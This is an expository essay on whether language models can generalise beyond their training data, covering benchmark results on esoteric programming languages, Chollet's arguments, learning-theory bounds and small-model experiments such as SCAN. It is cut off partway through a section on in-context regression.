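# Whether the abilities of AI systems are limited by their training data, and what follows for superintelligence

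## The claim, the counterclaim and the terms they use

A large language model is a program that writes text, including computer code, after training on a very large amount of human-written text. Researchers disagree about how far such a model's abilities can extend beyond the examples in its training data. Some expect progress to slow or stop at the limits of that data, while others expect models to go well beyond them, perhaps to superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

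*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five leading models on the same 80 short programming problems in several languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python. In five "esoteric" languages, which hobbyists invented as curiosities, no model scored above 11.2%, even though the prompt included the language's documentation. On the code-sharing site GitHub, 684,596 projects carry the Python tag, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 86 for Befunge-98, two of the esoteric languages. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move a pointer along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. Befunge-98 programs run in two dimensions across a grid.

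The low scores may reflect the difficulty of the languages as well as the shortage of training examples. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that these languages are hard by design, and a good Python programmer would struggle with them too. Rarity alone doesn't predict the scores. The 11.2% was on Befunge-98, while the best score on Brainfuck, which has over twenty times as many projects, was 6.2%.

In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) tested models on Gleam and MoonBit, two ordinary programming languages so new that the models' training data probably held almost nothing in them. Four models (GPT-4o, o3-mini and two from the Qwen family, all old by now) solved 59–89% of a hard problem set in Python and Java, but only 0–1% in the new languages. But the models had no manual in that run, and a person who had never seen Gleam would also score about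 zero without one. The more telling result is that further training on the little Gleam and MoonBit code available raised scores on the hard set to only about 15%, and a refined version of the method raised them to somewhat above 25%.

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave models the same test with tools. The models could edit files, run code and try again in four of the five esoteric languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 99.7% of the problems. For Brainfuck, it mostly wrote Python programs that print Brainfuck code instead of writing the code directly. When the experimenters forbade this, its Brainfuck score fell from 79 problems out of 80 to 29, still far more than the 5 it solved in the earlier test with five rounds of feedback.

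Both camps can cite this result. Those who believe training data limits ability will point out that the model relied on Python, the language with plenty of examples. Their opponents will answer that generalising, for people as well, consists of turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. Sharma and colleagues don't claim that the languages were entirely new to the models, because nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data.

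### How a model gets its abilities

In pretraining, the first stage, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a loss of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss is near zero if *p* was near 1 and large if *p* was small. Gradient descent then shifts the network's internal numbers, called weights, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After a vast number of these steps, the developers have a base model, which continues any text plausibly.

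Developers usually then train the base model on examples of good answers, and after that with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several attempts at a problem and a verifier scores them. The verifier may be a program, a proof checker, the rules of a game or a judge, as long as it can check whether an answer is right. The training program then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely, so the model can learn from attempts that no person wrote.

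Both stages use labelled data, meaning examples that come with a right answer or a trustworthy score. In pretraining, the text already contains the labels, since the next token is the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the verifier labels each attempt after the model makes it. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in the Keras blog post *The future of deep learning* that the source of the labels makes no fundamental difference. Defenders of broad generalisation think it may matter a great deal, because a verifier can label attempts that no human ever made.

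A capability is a kind of task that a system can complete reliably under stated conditions. The conditions matter because GPT-5.4, for example, can reliably program in Brainfuck if it can run code and write generators, but not if it must answer in one go.

### The claim

Chollet gave the claim its classic form, a geometric argument, in *The limitations of deep learning*, a May 2017 post on the Keras blog. A network treats every input as a list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. A colour photograph of 150 by 150 pixels is a list of 67,500 numbers, and almost every point in the space of such lists is coloured noise. The manifold hypothesis holds that real data, such as photographs, lie on or near a much lower-dimensional surface within the space, called the data manifold. A photograph of a cat can be moved along this surface by changing a few things, such as the angle of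 the cat's head or the brightness of the light. Chollet compared the data to a crumpled paper ball and the network to a person who uncrumples it, with each layer making one small movement.

Each movement has to be smooth because gradient descent works by following slopes. He inferred from this that a network can learn only a smooth mapping from one manifold to another, and only where the training data sample the mapping densely. A network given input that departs from those data will, he wrote, "break in the most absurd ways". He wrote that a network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, whereas people worked out the physics and needed one or a few. He called the way networks learn local generalisation and the way humans learn extreme generalisation.

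He also predicted that programming, along with anything else that requires reasoning, would remain out of reach for deep learning models however much data they received. The perfect Python scores show that he was wrong. The weak step in his argument seems to be the one about smoothness. A model that writes one token at a time and takes each token back in as input is carrying out a many-step procedure, which can branch and loop in ways that a single smooth mapping can't. The other half of the argument, that reliable skill needs dense examples, doesn't depend on the claim about smoothness, and Chollet has kept it. *Fundamentals of machine learning*, a chapter of his Manning textbook, still ranks dense coverage of the data manifold above cleverness in the model.

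Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, restated the claim in a form that is harder to refute. He argued that developers can reach any level of skill at a task if they can give a system unlimited data or built-in knowledge, so a high score is weak evidence of the system's own ability to generalise. He defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, and ranked systems by how far they generalise. A program that plays noughts and crosses by listing every position doesn't generalise at all. Local generalisation is the ability to handle new cases from a known and densely sampled distribution, as when a classifier labels cat pictures that were not in its training set. Broad generalisation covers a whole field of activity, including unforeseen situations, and his example is a robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered. Extreme generalisation extends to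 entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet also distinguished tasks that are new to both the system and its developers from tasks that are new only to the system, which its developers may have known about and prepared it for. This distinction matters for every test of the claim.

In Chollet's mature view, a language model given the right data can reach any level of skill at any task and still fail to pick up a new skill on the spot. He describes language models as stores of small programs that they "memorize, fetch, apply", in a statement reproduced in the forum post *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*. He allows an exception for models that run inside a search loop, according to another post, *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*. That is a big exception now that coding agents routinely write, run and revise programs.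 In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he would change his mind if he saw a "critical mass" of cases in which a model adapts on the fly to tasks that are new relative to its training data. As of late 2025 he was not persuaded, at least about pretraining. The abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) says that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". The report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), on a contest built around his ARC-AGI puzzle tests, likewise concluded that the reasoning of AI systems remains limited by what their knowledge covers.

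James Betker reached a related view after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. In *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023), he wrote that models trained for long enough on the same dataset converge to the same behaviour, whatever their architecture or settings. He reported that quite different kinds of image generator ended up producing the same images. He concluded that the dataset determines what a model does, and that everything else is a means of using computing power efficiently to approximate that dataset.

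This is an experienced engineer's observation, without published measurements, and it is a different claim from Chollet's. Data can determine a model's behaviour without limiting it to the examples they contain. For example, two students who learn arithmetic from the same book will agree about sums that the book doesn't contain. Betker's post also describes models that imitate a fixed dataset, whereas under reinforcement learning the dataset grows during training and the model generates part of it.

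### The counterclaim

Defenders of broad generalisation say that models learn general procedures, which work far from the examples that produced them. One argument is that a network must predict an enormous variety of text with a limited number of weights. A table of answers to every sum would take up far more room than a method for adding, so training should favour the method wherever gradient descent can find it. Experiments are needed to show whether it does.

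There is some evidence that what models learn on one task carries over to others. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on Chollet's puzzles, reports that pretrained models not trained on the puzzles still had built-in tendencies that helped them combine known steps. These tendencies fall short of the ability to "adapt on the fly" that Chollet asked for, but a system that only stored memorised answers would not have them.

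The second part of the counterclaim is that models can help produce new data, so the limits of the data are not fixed. This already happens in a modest way for rare programming languages. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes MultiPL-T, which translates code from Python and other common languages into rare ones and then trains models on the result. The models improve significantly in the rare languages but still perform worse in them than in the common ones.

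### What "outside the data" can mean

Suppose we know a child's height at the ages of two, four, six and eight. Estimating the height at five is interpolation, an answer for a case between known examples. Estimating it at forty is extrapolation, an answer for a case beyond them. If we assume the child keeps growing six centimetres a year, we will predict an adult more than three metres tall. Extrapolation can work with the right rule, but the four measurements aren't enough to tell us what that rule is.

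When each example consists of thousands of numbers, it is no longer obvious what it means for a new case to lie "between" the examples. The standard geometric definition uses the convex hull, the region that contains every weighted average of the examples. A case inside the hull counts as interpolation and a case outside it as extrapolation. This definition fits badly with the data manifold. The pixel-by-pixel average of two photographs is inside the hull, but it looks like a double exposure and lies off the manifold of ordinary photographs. A new ordinary photograph can lie on the manifold but outside the hull, and in high dimensions it nearly always does.

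A third sense of "outside" is about frequency. The training distribution is the range of examples that developers trained a model on, together with how often each kind occurs. Its support is the set of cases that have any chance of appearing. For text, the support is close to useless as a boundary, since almost any string of characters might appear somewhere on the internet. People therefore call a case out-of-distribution if it is either impossible or very rare under the training distribution. Brainfuck programs are outside in this sense because they are rare, though nobody thinks that training sets lack them entirely.

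Finally, a case may need a skill that no example shows. This sense can apply when the others don't, and vice versa. The statement of a famous unsolved problem in mathematics appears on thousands of web pages, so it is ordinary as text, but none of those pages contains a correct solution. The sum of two random fifty-digit numbers is almost certainly absent from any training set, but finding it takes only school arithmetic.

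### Four readings of "bounded by the data"

The claim that a model can't go outside its training data is as ambiguous as the word "outside". It has at least four meanings, and multi-digit addition shows how they differ. The method taught in school combines a few skills: adding two digits, carrying a one if the total is more than nine, and moving one column to the left.

1. *Near copies.* The model can do only what closely resembles a stored example. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a large training set might cover a good share of them. Of ten-digit pairs there are about 8 × 10¹⁹, which no training set could cover. A model with this limit would fail on nearly all sums of random ten-digit numbers.

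2. *Familiar combinations.* The model can combine skills, but only in ways that its data already combine them. If the data contain sums of up to five digits, it adds any two five-digit numbers, including pairs that no example contains. It fails at twenty digits. It also fails at adding in base eight if the data explain base eight on one page and addition on another and never put the two together.

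3. *New combinations, no new parts.* Twenty digits and base eight are now within reach, because the model can put known skills together in any way at all. (Chollet calls this compositional generalisation, the thing that his second set of puzzles tests, as The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3* explains.) What it can't do is come up with a missing component. Remove every example of carrying from the data and the model will still add 12,341 and 54,327, where no column passes nine, but it will get 17 + 25 wrong.

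4. *Human ceiling.* The model can learn anything that people do, and do it no better than the people who produced the data. If the writers of the training text slip in one long sum out of twenty, so does the model.

The new-combinations reading depends on what counts as a component skill. A model trained on no examples of carrying in arithmetic may still have seen many examples of counting, and of tens and units, so carrying could be called either a new skill or a combination of old ones. Someone who divides skills finely enough can describe almost any achievement as a recombination, and the limit then rules out almost nothing. To test this reading, an experimenter has to fix the list of component skills beforehand.

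The four also can't be ranked from strict to lenient. A model that could recombine every skill in its data, with no new parts, might well surpass every human being, since no one person has mastered law, organic chemistry and compiler design. It would stay within the limit on new parts but exceed the human ceiling. That ceiling looks doubtful even for simple addition. People make different mistakes, but the right answer is always the same, so a model that gives the most common answer could do better than each of the people it learned from. Selecting the data could have a similar effect. *On AI Scaling* considers a chess dataset with moves by strong and weak players, from which a developer can keep only the strong players' moves.

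Chollet's 2017 post is close to the near-copies reading. His later picture, in which a model fetches and applies stored programs, is closer to the familiar-combinations reading. Betker's observation is compatible with all four readings. The model that wrote Python to produce Brainfuck was clearly doing more than near-copying. It is harder to say whether it went beyond familiar combinations, because programs that write other programs, especially compilers, are common in public code. Only someone with access to the training data could find out how many of them write Brainfuck.

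## What learning theory proves about cases outside the training data

Learning theory is the mathematics of what a program can infer from examples. Its theorems hold regardless of what a company's training set contains, so outsiders can use them without seeing the data. But the theorems rest on assumptions that people who quote them in this debate often leave out.

### No free lunch

The most sweeping result is David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem. Roughly, no learning method does better than any other on unseen cases if we assume nothing about the world. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove a simple version. Suppose a program has to learn a label, 0 or 1, for each of the sixteen strings of four binary digits, from 0000 to 1111, and we show it the labels of eight. The other eight can be labelled in 2⁸ = 256 ways, all of which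 fit what the program has seen. Each unseen string has label 0 in half of these and label 1 in the other half, so if all 256 are equally likely, any guess has a 50% chance of being right. With *k* possible labels, the expected error on unseen cases is (*k* − 1)/*k*, the same as for blind guessing.

The theorem depends on the assumption that all labellings are equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter point out that someone who believed this would, after a thousand years of blue skies, think a green sky tomorrow just as probable as a blue one. Almost all the labellings in the average are patternless, like a record of coin tosses, so being good at finding patterns barely improves a method's average score. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) concludes that the theorem's relevance depends on how well a learner's built-in preferences match real-world problems.

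The theorem doesn't support the view that models perform well within the range of their training data and poorly outside it. Under its assumption, a program that had seen a million photographs of cats would do no better than chance on the next one, and neither would a person. Image classifiers do work, so the assumption is false in our world. But examples alone still never determine the answer in an unseen case, so a learner needs some preference among the rules that fit them. Mitchell drew this lesson in 1980, according to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023).

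### A bound on error in a new domain

Suppose, then, that the new cases have something in common with the old ones. In *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), Shai Ben-David and colleagues worked out how much a rule's error can grow when we move it from the distribution it learned from, the source, to another, the target. For yes-or-no labels, and leaving aside the uncertainty that comes from a finite sample, their bound is

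ε_T ≤ ε_S + ½*d* + λ

The term ε_T is the error on the target, which we want to know, and ε_S is the error on the source, which we can measure. The term ½*d* is a distance between the two distributions. It is the largest difference between how often two rules disagree on source cases and how often they disagree on target cases, over all pairs of rules the learner could have chosen. The joint error λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single available rule achieves, so it is small if one rule works well on both distributions.

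To prove the bound, let *h** be the rule with the smallest joint error. On the target, our rule can be wrong only where *h** is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most ½*d*, and on the source they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

The bound can be much higher than the actual error. Suppose a program learns whether water is liquid at a given temperature at sea level. Its training readings are spread evenly from −10 to 10 °C. It can choose any rule of the form "liquid above *T* degrees", and it correctly chooses *T* = 0, so its source error is zero. We then use it between 20 and 30 °C. The rules with *T* = 20 and *T* = 30 agree about every source reading and disagree about practically every target reading, so the distance is 1, the largest possible. The joint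 error is zero, since *T* = 0 is right in both ranges. The bound on the target error is therefore 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, which doesn't rule out the program being wrong every time, even though it is always right.

If the same program is used between 110 and 120 °C, where water is steam, it answers "liquid" every time and is always wrong. The source error is still 0 and the distance is still 1, but the joint error changes to 0.5. This is because the best available compromise is a rule with *T* above 120, which gets all the steam right but misjudges the half of the source readings that are liquid. Nobody can calculate the joint error without labelled readings from above 100 °C, which the program lacked.

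A high upper bound on error doesn't prove that a model will fail, only that we have no guarantee it will succeed. For large neural networks, the bound is probably close to useless. The available rules are so varied that, for nearly any two collections of text, some pair of rules will disagree on almost all of one collection and almost none of the other, which pushes the distance between the collections towards 1.

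### Inside and outside the hull

A more popular, geometric argument for a limit is that networks interpolate, so we can trust them only inside the convex hull of their training examples. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that interpolation in this sense can't explain their success, because new cases are hardly ever inside the hull.

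In 1988, Bárány and Füredi published a theorem about points drawn at random from a ball in *d* dimensions. If *N* examples are drawn and *N* is below 2^(*d*/2)/*d*, the chance that one more random point lies inside their convex hull goes to zero as *d* grows. For 100 dimensions, the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 11 trillion examples, though this is only a guide to the scale because the theorem describes a limit. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, supplied about a million training images, each a point in 150,528 dimensions.

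The reason is that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. In 100 dimensions, the outermost 5% of the radius contains 99.4% of the volume, so a new point almost always lies farther out than every example in some direction, even if it comes from the same distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also observes that, by the hull definition, ordinary generalisation in high dimensions already requires extrapolation.

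Real images don't fill a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues checked them directly. They also checked whether interpolation happens in the features that a trained network computes from the images. With 10 of the network's 512 features, picked at random, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share dropped to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30. They concluded that current models extrapolate almost all the time and that, since some of these models outperform people, being outside the hull doesn't indicate poor performance.

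Chollet's claim was about how densely the examples cover the manifold, which the hull doesn't measure. For example, a point on a circle never lies inside the polygon formed by other points on it, so by the hull definition every new point is extrapolation, even after a billion examples. But each new point then falls on a short arc between two known ones, and a learner that has found the circle can fill in the arc. Balestriero and colleagues simulated a similar case, a one-dimensional curve bending through a high-dimensional space. They correctly found that the curve's single dimension made interpolation no easier by the hull definition, because the hull depends on the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve.

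Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, looked for the compact space. To find how few dimensions could describe the activity in the last hidden layer of typical networks, he used an autoencoder, a network that compresses data through a narrow layer and then reconstructs them. The number was low, and lower for better models. In this compact space, most test cases lay inside the hull of the training cases. So whether a network interpolates or extrapolates depends on the space in which we draw the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot added that the hull doesn't seem to be the relevant criterion even in the compact space, which leaves neither side much reason to rely on it.

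### The cost of covering a manifold

If coverage of the manifold is what matters, we need to know what resources it takes. Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed an answer in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. When data are plentiful, a network's loss falls in proportion to *N*^(−α), where *N* is the number of weights and α is a positive constant. They theorize that the network maps the data onto a *d*-dimensional manifold and uses extra weights to divide it into ever smaller cells.

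The exponent α follows from a toy case. Dividing a unit cube in *d* dimensions into cells of side *s* takes *s*^(−*d*) cells, and the number of weights, *N*, is assumed to be proportional to the number of cells. Inside each cell, the model approximates a smooth curved function with a flat piece. The gap between the two is proportional to *s*², so the squared error is proportional to *s*⁴. Since *s* is proportional to *N*^(−1/*d*), the loss is proportional to *N*^(−4/*d*), so α ≈ 4/*d*.

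| | *d* = 8 | *d* = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent α | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Growth in weights that halves the loss | 4 times | 1,024 times |
| Growth in weights that cuts the loss tenfold | 100 times | 10 billion times |

On this theory, a learner that can only fill in the surface between its training examples has practically no chance of learning a skill whose examples lie on a forty-dimensional surface. The follow-up paper *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) traced the exponent for the amount of data to the same dimension, so when the dimension is high, adding examples also reduces error slowly, as adding weights does. This is about the best mathematical support for Chollet's picture of dense sampling.

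The theory did well in experiments where small networks learned to imitate randomly generated "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. It did less well for language models. Their exponent is about 0.076, which would imply 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. With 90 dimensions, the exponent should be 0.044, and halving the loss should take about six million times as many weights. With the observed exponent, it should take about nine thousand times as many.

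Sharma and Kaplan had allowed for this, since 4/*d* is only a lower limit on the exponent. If the function has a simple structure, the loss can fall much faster. For example, a forty-dimensional problem that splits into five eight-dimensional ones has an exponent of 0.5, provided the network finds the split. (They also mention the possibility that their method overestimates the dimension when a network mixes several manifolds together.) The gap might therefore be evidence, though weak, that language models exploit the way language breaks into parts. The theory applies only to new cases from the same distribution as the old ones and makes no prediction about cases off the manifold.

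### Straight lines beyond the data

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) predicts how networks of ReLU units behave outside the training data, meaning outside the support of the training distribution rather than outside the convex hull of the data. A ReLU unit outputs zero if its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged if it is positive. A network of these units computes a function made of flat pieces joined at kinks, so along any line from the origin the function is straight after the last kink. The paper shows that the network's predictions approach this straight line quickly as we move away from the origin. At distance *t*, the remaining error in the slope is of order 1/*t*.

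The proof covers networks with two layers, infinite width and infinitely small training steps. But in the paper's experiments, ordinary networks of various depths and widths also predicted along straight lines, starting almost at the edge of the training data.

Suppose we train such a network on *y* = *x*², with *x* between −1 and 1. Inside that range it can fit the curve very closely. The curve's slope at *x* = 1 is 2, so if the network continues with that slope, its output at *x* = 3 will be 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 instead of 9. At *x* = 10 its output will be 19 instead of 100. Training on more examples between −1 and 1 won't correct these errors.

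Two changes do help the network extrapolate. One is to build it from units that square their input. Xu and colleagues found that a two-layer network of this type extrapolated quadratic functions well, but a four-layer one didn't, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. The other is to give the network *x*² as an input. It then only has to learn a straight line, which gives 9 when extended to *x* = 3.

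A network needs suitable training data to extrapolate even a linear function. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network will learn such a function correctly everywhere if the examples cover every direction from the origin. In two dimensions, four examples are enough if they lie one unit to the left, to the right, above and below the origin. The network will then be right even at a point a thousand units away. When they restricted the examples to some directions in experiments, the errors outside the training data became much larger. They suggest that this is also why a classifier may fail on a camel in a meadow if every camel in its training photographs stood in a desert.

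Xu and colleagues then applied the idea to finding the shortest path through a network of roads. A classic algorithm repeatedly updates each town's distance from the start. It adds each neighbouring town's distance to the length of the connecting road, then keeps the smallest total. Taking the minimum is the only step that isn't linear. When the researchers built the minimum into the architecture, the learned part only had to add, and the system worked on larger maps with road lengths that were absent from its training data. When the architecture summed over the neighbours instead, it extrapolated badly. The choice mattered much less within the training range, so scores on familiar cases gave little indication of which design would fail outside it.

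In these examples a person supplied the missing step. Xu and colleagues suggest that pretraining on large amounts of unlabelled data could also supply it, because a network can learn useful features that the labelled examples don't cover. Their theorem doesn't directly apply to a language model, which multiplies internal quantities together and reads numbers as strings of digits. For such a model, a very large number is a longer string of familiar symbols, and whether trained transformers can handle longer strings has to be tested by experiment.

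### The preference for short programs

The strongest theoretical case for extrapolation starts from the no-free-lunch result that a learner must favor some rules over others, and assumes that it favors simple ones. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a very short program prints it, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff used this idea to weight programs by length, with each extra bit halving the weight.

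Lattimore and Hutter studied a learner that picks the simplest labelling consistent with its examples. If the labelled examples are a small random fraction of all cases, and the list of cases is itself simple, the learner's error rate on the remaining cases is at most about 2*K*/*m*, where *K* is the complexity of the true rule in bits and *m* is the number of labelled examples. With a rule of 1,000 bits and a million examples, that is 0.2%. The bound depends on the complexity of the rule rather than the dimension of the data, so a learner that prefers simple rules can avoid the data requirements in the table above.

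Random selection is essential, though, as Lattimore and Hutter show with the sixteen four-digit binary strings. Each string's label is its first digit, and the learner sees only the first eight strings, 0000 to 0111, all labeled 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for all eight remaining strings.

With addition, by contrast, a preference for simplicity leads the learner to the right rule. Suppose a learner sees only sums of up to five digits. The ordinary method for adding works at any length, while a program that adds correctly up to five digits and then does something else needs extra code to specify where to stop and what to do next. The general rule is therefore shorter, and the learner will get twenty-digit sums right without having seen any. However far a new case is from the training data, a preference for simplicity leads the learner to the right answer when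 the true rule is the shortest one that fits the data, and misleads it when a shorter wrong rule fits as well.

A preference for short descriptions also limits novelty. *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry* (Amornbunchornvej, 2025) analyses a learner that adds a new concept only if the concept explains enough past error to justify the length of its description. Such a learner never adopts a concept unrelated to errors it has encountered, although those errors may come from experience it has simulated. Amornbunchornvej doesn't claim that language models work this way.

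No real system can run Lattimore and Hutter's method in full, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Whether gradient descent has a similar enough preference for simplicity is an open question. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* argues that it does, and notes that such a bias can beat chance by a wide margin if the target is less than maximally complex. But a bias towards simple functions is much weaker than a guarantee of finding the shortest program.

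### The Novelty Horizon

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, try to show that tasks outside the training data are impossible for a language model. They define a horizon beyond which a model can't reliably perform a task. A task lies beyond it if the output falls outside the convex hull of the support of the training data, if the task needs causal reasoning that the learned correlations don't contain, or if it concerns information that first appeared after the training data end.

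Kimuya and colleagues justify the hull condition by saying that the model is a "statistical interpolator" with no capacity to extrapolate, which assumes what they need to prove. Their argument would also rule out most ordinary image classification, since Balestriero and colleagues found that nearly all ordinary test images lie outside the hull, and networks classify them anyway. Drawing the hull in a compact space like Bonnasse-Gahot's would bring most of those images back inside. But Kimuya and colleagues ask only for "an appropriate vector space", so we can't tell which tasks the condition excludes. The network that learned a linear function from four examples is also a proven, though idealised, case of correct answers far outside the hull.

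The condition about time doesn't distinguish between what a model hasn't been told and what it can't work out. As worded, it covers the date of a future eclipse, which follows from laws already known, and a proof of any theorem that was unproved when training ended, though models have by now produced some such proofs. Kimuya and colleagues add that the trouble arises where the future departs from past patterns. That is more reasonable, but it amounts to saying that a model fails when the patterns it relies on stop holding, which is also true of people.

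Kimuya and colleagues offer an experiment for the remaining condition, the causal one. They asked GPT-5.2 to write programs that invent ten minutes of readings from a short circuit. One prompt gave only the basic voltages and currents, and the other described the full procedure for an unusual circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. They then compared the output with real measurements. In the invented data, resistance equalled voltage divided by current to within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, while the real readings were off by about 0.006 ohms. They take this near-perfect agreement as a sign that the model has no grasp of measurement. But they had asked for "computed short resistance" in the first prompt and told the model to compute resistance correctly in both, so a program that divides voltage by current was following their instructions.

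Even with the full procedure, the model made other mistakes in physics. It put every reading below 0.3 volts, where the diodes' effect is missing, and its current tended to fall as the voltage rose, which can't happen in an ordinary resistor. These mistakes fit the view that models do badly on rare combinations of familiar things. But they come from one model and one circuit, and no engineer attempted the same task from the same written description.

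Kimuya and colleagues do not claim that language models can never generate novel data. They suggest that a model could cross the horizon by passing the problem to a circuit simulator, though they would no longer count the combination as a pure language model. If they are right, we can infer little from the horizon about coding agents, which already write and run their own programs.

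## Small models trained from scratch on known data

Theory leaves open whether gradient descent finds general rules or merely stores cases, so researchers have turned to experiments. Outsiders can't inspect the data used to train commercial models, but researchers can train a small network entirely on data they generate with a short program. They then know exactly what the training data contains and can deliberately leave out a whole kind of case. But the tasks are artificial, and most of the networks are tiny by commercial standards.

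### A verb learned in isolation

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, an early and much-copied test of this kind, in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). A network receives a command such as "walk twice" and has to write out the actions, WALK WALK. Longer commands add words like "around", "right", "thrice" and "and". In one version, the training set uses "walk", "run" and "look" in all sorts of commands but "jump" only by itself. The network then has to translate commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". People find this easy. Anyone who hears that "dax" is a verb can make sense of "dax twice" without knowing what daxing is.

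Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) recounts that these networks scored almost perfectly when the experimenters divided the commands at random into training and test sets. They did very badly on commands such as "jump twice" when training had shown "jump" only by itself, and on action sequences longer than those in training. "Jump twice" is a new combination of known parts, so the first failure fits the familiar-combinations reading of the claim.

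*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested new arrangements of familiar words instead of a nearly unknown verb, and found considerable, though not systematic, generalisation. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributed the failure to the training set, in which "jump" never occurs next to another word. The networks had learned that regularity along with the useful ones. An architecture that handled sentence structure and word meaning separately did much better.

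Six years after the first test, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, largely solved the isolated-verb problem by changing the training. They trained a standard transformer, the design behind today's language models, on a stream of short episodes, each with its own miniature language and randomly generated rules. In each episode, the network gets a few instructions with their correct outputs, then a new instruction that uses one of the words in a combination it hasn't seen. Because the rules change between episodes, the network can't rely on memorised meanings and has to learn to work out what the words mean from the examples and then combine them.

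After training, Lake and Baroni froze the network's weights and gave it the same test as 25 people, who saw 14 examples in an invented language and answered 10 queries. The people were right 80.7% of the time. The most systematic of ten trained networks was right 82.4% of the time when the experimenters sampled its answers at random, and always right when they took its top choice. The training answers included typical human mistakes at about the human rate, which makes the close match with people less striking. On SCAN's isolated verb, a version of the method reduced the error rate to below 1%.

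This shows that the transformer architecture doesn't prevent a model from using a known word in new ways. But Lake and Baroni designed the training episodes to practice the skill that the test requires. In Chollet's terms, the task was new to the system but not to its developers. And the benchmark tests covered new words and word combinations, but not new sentence structures.

### Choosing among known families

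A language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. In 2023 two groups studied it using numbers instead of words. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni of Google DeepMind trained transformers with 9.5 million weights on about a billion prompts each (*Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, 2023). Every prompt listed some inputs to a new function with their outputs, and the transformer had to predict the output for one more input.

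The functions came from a few known families. One contained linear functions of 20 inputs with all 20 coefficients nonzero, and another contained linear functions with only two nonzero coefficients. A network trained on both families did about as well on each as a network trained on that family alone, and the specialised networks were close to the theoretical optimum. So the network trained on both could identify the family from the examples. A network trained only on functions with two nonzero coefficients did badly on functions with 20, though both kinds are linear.

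Yadlowsky and colleagues then trained a network on straight lines and cosine waves, both of which it predicted well. On weighted sums of a line and a wave, its predictions were reasonable when one of the two dominated but erratic when both contributed substantially. It also predicted poorly on waves with very low or very high frequencies. The training frequencies averaged 1, and fewer than one wave in ten million had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

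They concluded that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data cover than on any built-in ability to generalise. The result fits the familiar-combinations reading, but it is a weak test of whether networks can combine functions. Each of the billion training prompts came from a pure line or a pure wave, so the best possible predictor for those data would assign zero probability to a sum of the two. Training therefore did not favour learning that functions can be added. A more demanding experiment would train on many kinds of sum and hold out one.

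### When a rule costs less than a list

Raventós, Paul and colleagues at Stanford (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, asked how varied a network's training tasks must be before it stops relying on them. They trained transformers on linear functions of eight inputs. Each task was one set of eight coefficients, and each prompt gave up to 16 noisy examples of one task. The researchers trained each network on a fixed number of different tasks, ranging from a handful to about a million across networks, and then tested it on tasks it had never seen.

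They could compare its answers with two known methods. One stores the list of training tasks. It checks how well each stored task fits the examples and predicts with a weighted average, in which a task's weight is proportional to

exp(−*S* / 2σ²)

where *S* is the sum of its squared errors on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. Nothing can beat this method on the training tasks. The other method is ridge regression, a standard way to fit a line, which keeps no list and calculates the coefficients afresh from the examples. It is the best method for tasks in general.

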